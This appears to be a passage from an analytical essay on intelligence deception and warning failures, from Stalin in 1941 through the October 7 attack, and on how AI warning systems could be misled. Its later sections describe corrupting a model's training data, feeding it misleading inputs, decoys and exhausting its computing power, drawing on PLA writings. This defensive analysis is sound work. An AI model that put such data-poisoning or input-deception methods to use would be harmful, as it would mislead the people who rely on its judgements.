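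Discrediting a source is harder if the defender already trusts it. The Germans kept trusting the British double agent even after the British tried to expose him, which Heuer cites as an extreme example of how people explain away contrary evidence. He also describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told some that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their answers. Participants kept the impression this gave them of their own ability even after learning that the feedback was fake.

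This stubbornness gives a trusted source some protection that software may not. If an attacker convinces the operators that a long-serving agent is false, the software can delete all of the agent's reports and recalculate its estimates within minutes. It is safer to keep the reports and calculate the estimate both with and without them. If the difference is large, the estimate depends heavily on whether the accusation is true, and an attacker would have had good reason to invent it.

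### The warnings Stalin rejected

Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, quotes a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin received before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Stalin dismissed them as disinformation or provocation. According to Mallinson's review of Jonathan Dimbleby's history of the invasion, Stalin scribbled on one report, "This is no source but a disinformer."

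The deception scholar Barton Whaley blamed a German deception campaign for the Soviet failure to expect Hitler's attack. A contemporary review of his book *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) contrasts this with two other explanations, that Soviet intelligence was inept and that Stalin refused to accept that Hitler would attack. An important part of the campaign was the story that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking. An account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare explains that this story made the German troops look like a means of forcing concessions from Stalin. Many Soviet intelligence reports predicted both war and blackmail, and anyone who believed in the blackmail could conclude that war might not come.

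Stalin was therefore right that disinformation had contaminated his intelligence, but he couldn't tell which reports were false. According to the same account, he applied the label to whatever he chose not to believe.

Whaley wrote without most of the Soviet documents available to later historians. David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, drew on three published collections of them for a book that blames Stalin. HistoryNet quotes him as saying that Stalin insisted on "accepting German deception as truth" and rejected valid intelligence from his own sources. According to Murphy, Ivan Proskurov, head of military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime had him shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and prospered. Software trained on the judgements of analysts like Golikov would learn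 to flag reports their leader disliked.

Steury, a CIA historian, agrees that Stalin was responsible but thinks Murphy accepts too many of the reports as clear warnings. Some German troop movements in 1940 may have had nothing to do with an invasion, and Stalin had no particular reason to trust Churchill or Roosevelt. In an interview published as *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the Russian historian Kirill Anderson says that the warnings gave different attack dates and sometimes contradicted each other. These objections make Stalin's doubts about individual reports more reasonable, but they do much less to justify rejecting all of them, because an honest source can give a date that turns out to be wrong if the attacker postpones the attack.

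If each of the 87 warnings had a 90 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were false would be 0.9^87, or about 1 in 10,000. To reject them all, Stalin had to believe that they were connected, for instance because a single conspiracy lay behind them. Steury says that once Stalin was convinced of a conspiracy, the slightest ambiguity confirmed his belief in it.

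### The CIA and Yuri Nosenko

A similar belief in a single conspiracy damaged the CIA two decades later. Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, first contacted the CIA in 1962 and defected in 1964. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff, suspected that Nosenko was part of a vast Soviet plan to deceive the United States. So did two leaders of the CIA's Soviet division, Tennent Bagley and David Murphy, the same Murphy who later criticised Stalin for rejecting true warnings. Other CIA officers called this theory the "Monster Plot".

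The CIA imprisoned Nosenko for years. An internal review from 1976, parts of which the agency has since released (CIA, 2019), describes "outright inhumanity" and concludes that he was genuine from the beginning. Five specialists spent about six months on the review and found nothing that substantially supported the suspicions.

Nosenko had suggested that the CIA try to recruit two of his friends, Vladimir Suslov at the United Nations in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev in Paris. Both were Soviet diplomats who drank heavily and enjoyed life abroad, and the agency had independent evidence that they might be open to recruitment. Such confirmation normally makes a lead more credible, but the Soviet division wrote in July 1964 that the evidence supported "our suspicion that he is being offered to us". According to the review, the Monster Plot "shattered the whole basis for confirmation", because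 officers who think one adversary controls every source can't treat any of them as independent.

If confirmation of a defector's leads makes deception more likely, a failure to confirm them must make it less likely. Suppose that other sources confirm 80 percent of a false defector's leads, because the KGB arranges it, and 60 percent of a genuine defector's leads. Each confirmed lead then raises the odds that the defector is a plant by a third. But 20 percent of the false defector's leads and 40 percent of the genuine one's go unconfirmed, so each unconfirmed lead halves those odds. Analysts who count both results as signs of deception have stopped learning from the evidence. Operators can check software for the same fault by giving it the same report with and without confirmation and seeing whether it rates deception as more likely both times.

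The suspicion was harmful because nearly all of the CIA's best human sources on the Soviet bloc before 1970 had volunteered. One of them, Oleg Penkovsky, had so much trouble getting anyone to accept him that he wrote to the Queen and President Eisenhower. Angleton thought Penkovsky, too, was spreading disinformation, but other leaders overruled Angleton, and Penkovsky's information was still valuable in 1976. Rejecting all volunteers would have kept out some planted agents, but also most of the agency's best sources.

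The reviewers couldn't determine how many sources the agency lost. They had no time to search most of the relevant files, and they relied partly on the views of senior officers who had lived through the affair. One of their arguments that Nosenko was genuine is also weak. They say there was no record of the Soviet Union infiltrating a major Western government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen, but a successful plant would not appear in the record. They accept that nobody can be certain about any defector.

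Angleton and his colleagues also had reasons to worry, because the Soviets did have spies inside Western intelligence, including George Blake in Britain and Heinz Felfe in West Germany. An officer quoted in the review thought Murphy had turned to the Monster Plot after years of failed operations because it explained all the failures.

### Why alertness alone doesn't help

Heuer's first explanation for over-suspicion is memory. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall examples. Deceptions are easy to recall because historians write books about the successful ones and rarely about the many operations that involved no deception. Deception can also explain almost any evidence, and it is a satisfying explanation because it makes confusing events look planned when the real cause may have been a blunder or a misunderstood order.

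As evidence, Heuer cites ten cases in which Whaley found that detailed war plans had reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five of the fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fakes. Ten cases that Whaley happened to find can't establish an error rate, but they show that people can often be suspicious and still suspect the wrong documents.

False suspicion can also make a peaceful act look like a threat. In November 1977, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he meant to visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence judged this was most likely a cover for preparations to attack. The visit was genuine and led to a peace treaty. The mistake was understandable, because four years earlier Egypt had attacked after disguising its preparations as an exercise.

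Heuer admits that some tendencies work the other way. Analysts may feel they would never fall for a deception, and they may prefer not to consider the possibility because doing so makes all their evidence less useful. He does not claim to know which tendency is usually stronger.

He is more definite that telling analysts to be alert is a poor remedy. A magician's audience is alert, and the magician uses that alertness to direct its attention. A general warning about deception makes analysts doubt all their evidence, so they rely more on what they already believed and dismiss the reports that don't fit. The same can happen if operators respond to a scare by making a detector more sensitive. If it flags 90 percent of the lies and 30 percent of the true reports, it will produce 45 correct flags and 285 wrong ones from the 1,000 reports in the first example.

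Heuer recommends that analysts write down several explanations, some involving deception and some not, and list what they would expect to see under each. They should then give weight to evidence only if it is more likely under some explanations than others. They should also consider missing evidence by asking which signs should be visible if an enemy were planning an attack, and whether anyone has looked for them. For questions too large for one analyst, he suggests a separate counterdeception staff to make the case for deception.

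The Nosenko affair shows the risk of a counterdeception staff, since Angleton's staff already specialised in hostile deception. Heuer wanted the new staff to work alongside the analysts, without becoming an elite or a permanent devil's advocate. According to the CIA review, Angleton preferred to speak rather than write, and his staff never produced a complete, documented report on the threat it claimed to have found, so nobody could test the theory until he left. A counterdeception staff, or software that does the same job, should therefore have to put its evidence in writing and state what findings would change its conclusion.

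### When fakes make people doubt real evidence

AI-generated fakes can damage trust in true reports even when nobody believes the fakes. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, he thought this could make it harder for the United States to unite against an attack. His staff had played tricks on him with AI, and he said an outsider probably couldn't have told the difference. An unnamed counterintelligence official said every source of information would become "increasingly suspect".

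These officials' judgements don't measure how far trust has fallen, but there is some evidence from the public. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026) cites a 2023 University College Cork study that found people wrongly dismissing real footage of the war in Ukraine as deepfakes. GovConWire also describes a NATO exercise in late 2025 in which deepfakes fooled experienced war planners. The company that supplied the fakes sells software to detect them, so it has an interest in the result. The two findings are still compatible, because people can believe fakes and also reject genuine evidence.

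An attacker could get true reports rejected on purpose. Suppose ten genuine videos on social media show tanks on a train heading for the border. The attacker posts 90 crude fakes of the same train, some with obvious errors. Only one video in ten is then real, and a defender who has seen a dozen of the fakes may ignore the rest of the videos, including the real ones.

Fakes on social media don't make the defender's own satellite photograph of the train any less reliable, so a system should estimate how common deception is separately for each channel. It also helps to record where each image came from and who has handled it since. If the defender can trace even one of the ten genuine videos to a known person who filmed it, they can rely on that video despite the 90 fakes.

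## Checking a judgement that no attack is coming

An attacker doesn't have to discredit true reports if the defender already believes that no attack is coming, because the defender will find harmless explanations for the reports. That belief is usually correct, since attacks are rare, and each quiet year strengthens it. It also goes unchecked, because without an alert people have no prompt to look at the evidence again.

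### Why existing beliefs are easy to exploit

American deception planners have a rule, called Magruder's principle, that it is easier to strengthen a belief the opponent already has than to change it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who delayed a much larger Union army at Yorktown in 1862 by repeatedly marching the same soldiers past it. The Union commander, George McClellan, already tended to think he was outnumbered.

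Bayes' rule shows why this works. Suppose two defenders will each mobilise when the probability of attack reaches 20 percent. The first starts at 1 percent and the second at 50 percent. Signs of the attacker's preparations, with a combined likelihood ratio of 30, then raise the first defender's estimate to 23 percent and the second's to 97 percent. To stop the first from mobilising, the attacker has to reduce the odds by only about a sixth, which one weak false report can do. To stop the second, the attacker has to reduce the odds by a factor of 120, which would take seven independent reports, each twice as likely in peacetime as before an attack.

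*Deception Maxims*, a study for the CIA from about 1980, tested the principle on historical cases, drawing on Whaley's collection:

| | Cases | Surprise followed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception fitted what the victim expected | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Deception went against it | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The gap between 96 and 81 percent depends on only eight failures, four in each row. If expectations made no difference, at least four of the eight would fall in the smaller group by chance about once in 44 tries, which looks like fair evidence for the principle. The evidence would be weaker if historians had counted one of those four failures as a surprise, because the figure would then be about once in 12.

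The classification is also open to doubt, because historians usually decide what a victim expected after they know what happened, and may conclude that a victim who fell for a story had expected it all along. The figures are better evidence that planners favour stories that fit the victim's expectations, as 110 of the 131 deceptions did. Deceptions that went against expectations often worked too, so a defender isn't safe just because a story is unwelcome or surprising.

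### Hitler and the Pas de Calais

The Allies used Magruder's principle before the Normandy landings of June 1944. Hitler and most of his generals expected the main invasion at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. To reinforce this belief, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England under General George Patton, and their double agents gave the Germans details about it. In late May Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that he expected diversionary landings in several places, including Normandy, before the real one across the Straits of Dover. The ambassador reported this to Tokyo in a cipher that the Americans could read, so the Allies knew that their deception was working.

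The German belief that the main attack would come near Calais survived the landing on 6 June because Hitler had predicted a diversionary landing in Normandy. The landing was about equally likely whether Normandy was the main attack or a feint, so it barely helped the Germans tell which it was. On 9 June the double agent known as Garbo reported that it was a feint, and the German command halted armoured reinforcements it had ordered towards Normandy. Strong forces stayed near Calais for about six weeks.

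A second invasion needed an army, so a count of the Allied divisions still in England could have exposed the deception. But the Germans had already accepted a figure that was far too high, partly because it included invented divisions under Patton's command.

### What takes the place of belief in software

Software can be deceived in the same way, because its prior (the probability it assigns to an attack before the latest evidence) has the same effect as a person's initial belief. In the example above, the defender who started at 1 percent was much easier to reassure. If a model estimates its prior from the past five years, an opponent who has kept quiet for that long has already lowered it.

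Training data also determine how much each sign counts, and they may contain no example of an exercise that turned into an attack. With a language model, the documents and question the user supplies also affect the judgement. If the user asks why a militant group has become more moderate, the model may give reasons without addressing whether the group has changed.

Leaving a hypothesis off the list can do the most damage. If a system considers only an exercise, rocket fire and a small raid, it gives a mass invasion a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Signs of an invasion will instead raise the probability of a small raid or an exercise, and the system may report the wrong answer with high confidence.

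### What Israel believed about Hamas

On 7 October 2023, about 5,000 fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, and its allies broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. In February 2025, the Israeli army released findings from an investigation into its own failure. The army had wrongly assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", according to an English summary quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Israeli intelligence thought the group cared more about governing Gaza.

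Herzi Halevi, who commanded the army at the time, gave the same account in November 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*, he said the army, the Shin Bet (Israel's internal security service) and the political leadership had all held this view. But Bergman and Robovitz (2026) write that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had concluded that Hamas was not deterred. Their Hebrew article, *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions*, disputes the 55-page account of events that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, published in 2026.

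The majority had evidence for its view. Hamas had stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller Palestinian group, most recently in May 2023. But a group saving its strength for a large attack would also have stayed out. Few people were comparing the evidence with that possibility, so Hamas's restraint seemed to show that it was deterred.

The belief also limited what Israeli planners prepared for. They thought a ground attack might come through up to eight points on the border, according to DW, but Hamas used more than 60. Handel, a scholar who blames surprise on how leaders think, described a paradox in which the riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, which makes it less risky. In this case, an invasion seemed irrational, and therefore unlikely, because it would bring ruin on Gaza.

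### How Hamas encouraged the belief

Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* summarises the army's findings on deception. Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, thought success depended on total surprise. Hamas publicly sought a ceasefire while it prepared to overrun the Israeli division on the border. It also passed Israel information about Islamic Jihad. Its members reportedly used channels they could assume Israel was monitoring to talk about avoiding a new war, and used wired phones for the real planning.

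The reassuring conversations are the least certain part of this account. *Guard down*, an early analysis from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, says only that Hamas probably fed false information through tapped lines and Israel's own informers. Israeli officers also have an interest in describing the deception as brilliant, because that makes their mistake look more excusable. Some of the calm may not have been deception. Zitun reports that Hamas delayed the attack by two years because it had to spend its resources on the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the delay made Israel more complacent.

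Some reports say Hamas first meant to attack at Passover in April 2023 but called it off when it saw Israeli forces change their positions. The army reportedly recorded the episode as a false alarm, which would make it a case of the warning paradox. If these reports are true, Israel's judgement in October rested partly on mistaking a correct warning for a false one, and an analyst who warned again would have seemed to have been wrong once already.

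### The warnings people dismissed

Israel had Hamas's attack plan, which Israeli intelligence officers called "Jericho Wall". According to Zitun, a version reached them in 2018 and they dismissed it as unrealistic. They obtained the plan again in 2022. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned that a recent Hamas exercise had closely followed the plan. Superiors reportedly called the idea "totally imaginative". Soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported fighters practising attacks and digging holes near the fence. Israeli television has reported that the head of a unit created to challenge accepted views sent four warnings in the three weeks before the attack.

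In 2025, a panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the army's inquiries. Direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to the panel's official summary, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. All Israel News reports that the panel also found that nobody had continuously tracked the Jericho Wall plan between August 2022 and the attack.

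Accounts still disagree about how far up the plan went. Earlier ones said the country's leaders never saw it, but Bergman and Robovitz say it reached Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the intelligence officer of the division on the border is considered to have firmly rejected the possibility of such a raid.

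### The night before the attack

*October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) describes newly cleared findings about five signs of unusual activity that Israeli intelligence received late on 6 October. Dozens of SIM cards became active in Gaza, rocket and anti-tank units moved, and Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, went into an emergency shelter.

Officers found a harmless explanation for each sign, mostly that they had seen the same thing before. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, they attributed the activity as a whole to Hamas's fear of an Israeli strike, because news had leaked of a cabinet meeting at which ministers discussed killing Hamas leaders.

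Yaron Finkelman, one of the generals who made this mistake in that night's discussions, had predicted it fourteen months earlier. In a classified meeting in July 2022, he concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only by disguising its preparations as an exercise, or by getting Israel to read its heightened readiness as fear of an Israeli attack, according to Ynetnews. He ordered preparations for a war based on the Jericho Wall plan, but nothing came of the order.

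The SIM cards show how misleading "we have seen this before" can be. The Shin Bet's inquiry found that its agents dismissed them because a similar number had become active at the same time a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). Halevi has said that it had happened before but not on the same scale. Suppose, for the sake of calculation, that an attack comes on one night in 10,000, and that a burst of SIM cards precedes half of all attacks. What matters is how often the same burst happens on quiet nights:

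| Bursts on quiet nights | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack that night |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | About 180 | 1.8%, or 1 in 56 |
| Once a month | About 15 | 0.15%, or 1 in 660 |

A sign that appeared once in the past year without an attack is still rare, so it can be strong evidence of a coming attack. The agents apparently took one harmless precedent as proof that the sign was harmless. They should have concluded that an attack was still unlikely but far more likely than on an ordinary night.

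Even the lower probability could justify a minor precaution. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful as waking the border troops for nothing, waking them is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1 percent. But Hamas watched Israeli movements, and the officers also had to consider that a visible change could reveal how Israel had learned of its preparations. They decided not to warn the troops. The attack began at 6:29 in the morning, and Ynetnews reports that 157 of the division's 671 soldiers on duty died that day.

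The army's investigators thought regular unannounced drills would have given the troops cover to prepare without exposing any sources. Many of the officers involved had seen only part of the evidence, and the investigators concluded that someone who had seen all of it would probably have raised an alert. Some details are still emerging. i24NEWS's *How Sinwar's secret message before October 7 was misread by Israeli intelligence* (2026) describes how intelligence officials wrongly linked a message from Sinwar about the coming attack to the kidnapping of Elizabeth Tsurkov, an Israeli researcher seized in Iraq.

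### Was reliance on AI to blame?

Some Israelis blame technology for the failure. Roni Numa, a retired general, is leading a separate army investigation into the Jericho Wall plan. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he said he was shocked that serious people in intelligence units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts. Such software may transcribe every word correctly and still miss what an expert would hear in a speaker's tone or choice of phrase. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) likewise writes that one of the failings Israel repeated from 1973 was to trust technology and neglect cultural understanding.

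Numa's remark is evidence of a bad idea about AI, but it doesn't show that the idea caused the surprise. He did not say how many experts the software had replaced, or identify a conversation that it had made to seem harmless. His investigation was still under way when he spoke. Many of the other technological failings had little to do with AI. Unit 8200 had reportedly stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios about a year before the attack, and its policy was not to follow lower-ranking commanders, both of which were human decisions about what to collect.

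There is much stronger evidence that people had warnings and rejected them. They had Hamas's attack plan and a correct interpretation of the July exercise, and on the last night the signs reached the army's most senior officers. In The National's *Intelligence experts discuss bitter aftermath of Israel’s October 7 inquiry*, Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli intelligence officer, thinks Unit 8200 may have relied too much on technology, but he also complains that nobody brought all the material together, which data fusion software is meant to do. On the public evidence, reliance on technology was not the main cause of the failure, though it may have made it worse, for instance by leaving fewer people who understood Hamas well enough to challenge the accepted view.

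There is also no good reason to think an AI warning system would have done better. If its developers had trained it on data from the years before the attack and on the same analysts' judgements, it would have learned to treat Hamas exercises as harmless and Jericho Wall as a fantasy.

Fuller findings will take time. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that a bill to create a state commission of inquiry, which Netanyahu had long opposed, passed a preliminary vote on 25 November 2026 by 65 to 50. It needs three more votes, and the commission would then have a year to publish an interim report. For now, the public record consists mainly of the armed services' investigations of themselves, leaks, and accounts by people with reputations to defend.

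### Asking what false calm would look like

Finkelman's prediction is an example of a useful check. Before accepting that an opponent is calm, analysts can list the signs they would expect to see if it were planning an attack and wanted to look calm. They can then compare that list with the signs they would expect if the calm were real. Many reassuring signs appear on both lists. Public offers of a truce, staying out of someone else's war and friendly messages through mediators all have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

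The remaining signs are those that a group could not easily give without weakening its ability to attack. A group planning an attack can say that it wants peace, but it will be reluctant to disband its assault units or let inspectors into its rocket stores. Zitun reports that Hamas finished forming its elite assault battalions in 2019, and talk of governing Gaza did not explain why it needed them.

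Private conversations are more persuasive than public statements, but only if the speakers don't know that anyone is listening. Suppose a defender taps a group's phone and hears a reassuring conversation ten weeks in a row. Suppose also that a group that wants calm has such a conversation in 80 percent of weeks, while a group that plans an attack has one in 20 percent of weeks if it doesn't know about the tap and stages one in 80 percent if it does.

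A system that assumes the tap is secret will divide the odds of an attack by four for each conversation, or by about a million in all. Now suppose there is an even chance that a group planning an attack would know about the tap. The ten conversations then multiply the odds by

0.5 + 0.5 × (1/4)^10 ≈ 0.5

The conversations only halve the odds of attack, and a hundred more would make almost no further difference. In general, the more likely an attacker is to know about a channel, the less its reassurance can reduce the odds. If that chance is one in ten, the reassurance can reduce them at most tenfold. Designers can build this limit into the software, using the list of channels that the attacker may know about.

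Analysts should do this exercise early and store the answers where the software can retrieve them. If someone enters "Hamas fears an Israeli strike" to explain a night's activity, the system could display the 2022 note in which analysts listed that explanation as a likely cover story.

### Keeping the attack hypothesis scored

Finkelman's warning had no effect partly because nobody kept testing it against new evidence. A system should always keep at least one attack hypothesis, however improbable it looks, and recalculate its probability whenever a relevant report arrives. The Jericho Wall plan would have been a good basis for such a hypothesis because it set out what Hamas intended to do and the training required. Analysts could have listed the steps and recorded which ones they had seen. The officer in Unit 8200 did this by hand when she compared the July exercise with the plan.

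Scoring the hypotheses side by side also exposes a common error in explaining signs away. The table uses invented figures for a night like 6 October. The percentages show how likely each sign is under each hypothesis.

| | Exercise | Fear of a strike | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the signs | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| SIM cards become active | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Rocket units move | 40% | 50% | 80% |
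| Leader enters a shelter | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Border is quiet | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| All four signs together | 0.36% | 0.9% | 23% |
| Probability after the signs | 21% | 34% | 45% |

An exercise explains the SIM cards fairly well but not the shelter, which fear of a strike would explain, though that fear doesn't account for the SIM cards. Analysts who take the signs one at a time can choose the harmless explanation that best fits each sign. The four signs then seem to have a 2.7 percent chance of occurring together without an attack, and the probability of attack comes out at only 15 percent. These analysts have in effect assumed that Hamas was both holding an exercise and fearing a strike that night, without accounting for how unlikely that combination is.

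Anyone who fills in such a table today already knows that the attack happened, and can easily choose figures that give the right answer. The calculation also treats the signs as independent under each explanation, although a single order to disperse might both move the rockets and send the leader to a shelter. A defender should therefore write down the figures in quiet times, and check whether changing them changes the answer much.

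Israel had a unit whose job was to argue against the accepted view, and it didn't prevent the surprise. People stop listening to a critic who keeps predicting attacks that don't come. A score is more likely to be useful if the defender ties it to a modest action in advance. For instance, at 1 percent someone might have to order an extra reconnaissance flight or explain in writing why they refused. It must also be possible for the score to fall. If every event raises it, the attack hypothesis has the same flaw as the CIA's theory that every Soviet defector was a plant.

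### Treating unusual quiet as evidence

Violent protests took place on the Gaza border on Fridays during the summer of 2023. Friday 6 October was so calm that an intelligence officer on duty had nothing to write in the daily report. Some commanders had brought their children to the base for the holiday. Zitun reports that Hamas had revived the protests in the month before the attack as part of its deception, and that Israeli intelligence did not flag the 24 hours of complete quiet as suspicious.

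Quiet can be evidence of a coming attack, because an attacker may want the defender to relax or may have called its people away to prepare. Suppose the border is quiet, with no protests, on 20 percent of ordinary Fridays and on 60 percent of Fridays just before an attack. A quiet Friday then triples the odds of an attack, and a Friday with protests halves them.

Tripling very small odds still leaves them very small, so quiet alone doesn't justify an alert, but it is a reason to check something else, such as whether known fighters are at home. The quiet on 6 October may have been weaker evidence than it looks now, because the protest organisers had announced an end to the protests about a week earlier, after Hamas promised Egypt that it would restore order. Calm was then to be expected whether or not Hamas was planning an attack. The more useful clue was that the calm had led Israel to weaken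 its defences by withdrawing some of the reinforcements it had sent to the border.

The defender also has to know whether an absence of signals means that nothing is happening or that the sensors missed it. If sensors would detect 90 percent of attack preparations, seeing nothing cuts the odds of an attack to about a tenth of what they were. If they would detect only 30 percent, it cuts the odds to about 70 percent of what they were. Once Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios, Israel could infer nothing from the lack of warnings from that source. A system that reports "no signs of preparation" should therefore state how likely it was to detect preparations if there were any, and list the channels that nobody was monitoring.

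An attacker who learns that the defender watches for unusual quiet will try to keep up the appearance of ordinary activity, as Japan did by sending false radio traffic from shore stations before Pearl Harbor. This takes people and equipment that the attacker may need elsewhere. It can also produce mistakes that another source reveals, such as radio messages from a barracks that satellite photographs show to be empty.

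## Protecting the data the system learns from and observes

All the checks described so far depend on data that an attacker can corrupt in three places. The attacker can change the scene that the sensors observe, for example with decoys. They can plant false material in the open sources that the system reads, such as news sites and social media. They can also tamper with the data that the system learned from, so that it later misreads true observations.

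| Point of attack | What the attacker wants | Main cost to the attacker | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observed scene | A wrong picture of its forces today | Materials, crews and sometimes real troops | Until someone recognises the fake |
| Open sources | False reports, or a false explanation for true ones | Little per item, more to keep the story consistent | As long as copies circulate |
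| Training data | Wrong judgements later, even from true observations | Getting the material into the data, often long in advance | Until the operators find it and retrain the system |

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by the American think tank IAPS, lists corrupted training data and misleading inputs as separate ways to compromise military AI. Both have worked in experiments with leading models, but they need different repairs. If a tank in a photograph turns out to be a wooden decoy, analysts can delete the sighting and recalculate. If the training data was corrupted, they have to work out which past judgements depended on it, and they may need a new model.

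### Decoys and false radio calls in Ukraine

On the night of 5 January 2025, Édouard Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. His unit was due to occupy a trench the next day and didn't know who held it. Russian forces were listening to the radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check. Maurin (2026) points out in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that the lie also served as reconnaissance, much as staged exercises can reveal a defender's alarm threshold.

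Russia also mixes unarmed drones into its air raids. They look enough like armed drones on radar that Ukraine treats them as threats. Maurin cites media reports that half of the drones launched were unarmed. The analyst Sam Bendett told CEPA, another American think tank, that telling the two kinds apart during an attack is extremely difficult, so Ukraine spends limited resources on every drone that approaches.

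Maurin puts the price of a decoy drone below $10,000 and that of a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand dollars or more. In a raid with 50 decoys, the attacker spends at most $500,000 on them, while shooting them all down with $500,000 missiles would cost the defender $25 million. Ukraine also builds an interceptor drone for about $2,500, so 50 cost $125,000. If most of them hit, the response costs less than the decoys. Inexpensive checks help a warning system in the same way, because its operators can afford to check every suspicious sighting.

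On the ground, decoys now take more work to use. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, a study based partly on visits to Ukraine, report that a decoy no longer works there without a false heat source, occasional radio transmissions and vehicle tracks leading to and from it. But a decoy doesn't have to fool anyone for long. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes Ukrainian air-defence decoys made of painted wood, metal and scrap. By the time the Russians recognise one, the real unit has had time to fire or move.

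It is less clear how well decoys work against software. Maurin wants deceivers to target the whole automated chain that detects and classifies objects, but he says he saw only people react to his radio call and is proposing that software could be deceived too. He also founded a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in the answer. He expects a new kind of fake to work best when it first appears, because systems can recognise it once they have been trained on confirmed examples.

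The side that adapts faster has an advantage. Ukrainian commanders told Ryan and Singer that drone operations change every two to three weeks. A system retrained every three months would face four to six rounds of changes before it learned from any of them. More frequent retraining shortens this delay but also lets the attacker's staged events influence the model sooner.

### What Chinese military writers propose

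PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, divides an enemy's AI into three targets (data, algorithms and computing power) and argues for attacking all three at once, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. Attacks on data include supplying junk data or corrupted examples and changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power range from striking data centres to transmitting large amounts of radio noise to keep the enemy's computers busy.

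Attackers can use up a warning system's computing power so that it falls behind on analysing reports. The report that matters may still be waiting, and users can't tell the backlog from a quiet day. The system should therefore show how many reports are waiting and which channels have stopped sending data.

These writings show what Chinese officers think is worth trying, but are weaker evidence of what they can do. Some of the ideas have reached training. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills. Chinese companies also advertise inflatable radar vehicles and camouflage against several kinds of sensor, but the advertisements give little indication of how the products would perform against foreign software.

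Western officers have proposed similar methods. Jacob Simpson argued in The Forge, an Australian military publication, in 2020 that the central goal should be to make an enemy lose trust in its own system. He thought a single successful deception might damage that trust permanently. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute, also suggest overwhelming an enemy's AI with false signals so that commanders stop relying on it. If one embarrassing decoy leads a defender to switch off a system that is usually right, the attacker gains far more than the decoy alone would have achieved. Operators should correct the channel that the decoy fooled and keep using the other channels, unless those share the same weakness.

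### Open sources and civilian data

Warning systems also use data that people collect for civilian purposes. Ryan and Singer describe how analysts estimate artillery fire in Ukraine from NASA's free online map of fires, and how data from the fitness app Strava revealed American facilities abroad.

In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco and Bresnick (2026) argue that using AI to analyze large amounts of data makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy. Armed forces in the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting decision-support software, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases. Probasco and Bresnick add that the strategy could also profoundly affect civilian use of data.

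Fire services as well as military analysts use fire maps like NASA's, so an army that planted false fires in the data to confuse enemy analysts could also send fire crews to the wrong place. If people then stopped trusting the map, they might react too slowly to real fires. Ship positions and traffic data also have both military and civilian uses. A defender that relies on such data should ask its suppliers to report errors quickly, because civilian users may notice the corruption first.

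An attacker can also use open sources to explain away something it can't hide. In 2024 Ukraine gathered troops in its Sumy region before attacking the neighbouring Russian region of Kursk. According to Ryan and Singer, Ukraine spread false stories explaining why the troops were there and suggesting that it couldn't mount an offensive, and Russia concentrated on the eastern front. Software that compared the troop sightings with the public story would have found that they agreed, but the agreement would have meant little because Ukraine controlled both.

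### How little training data an attacker needs

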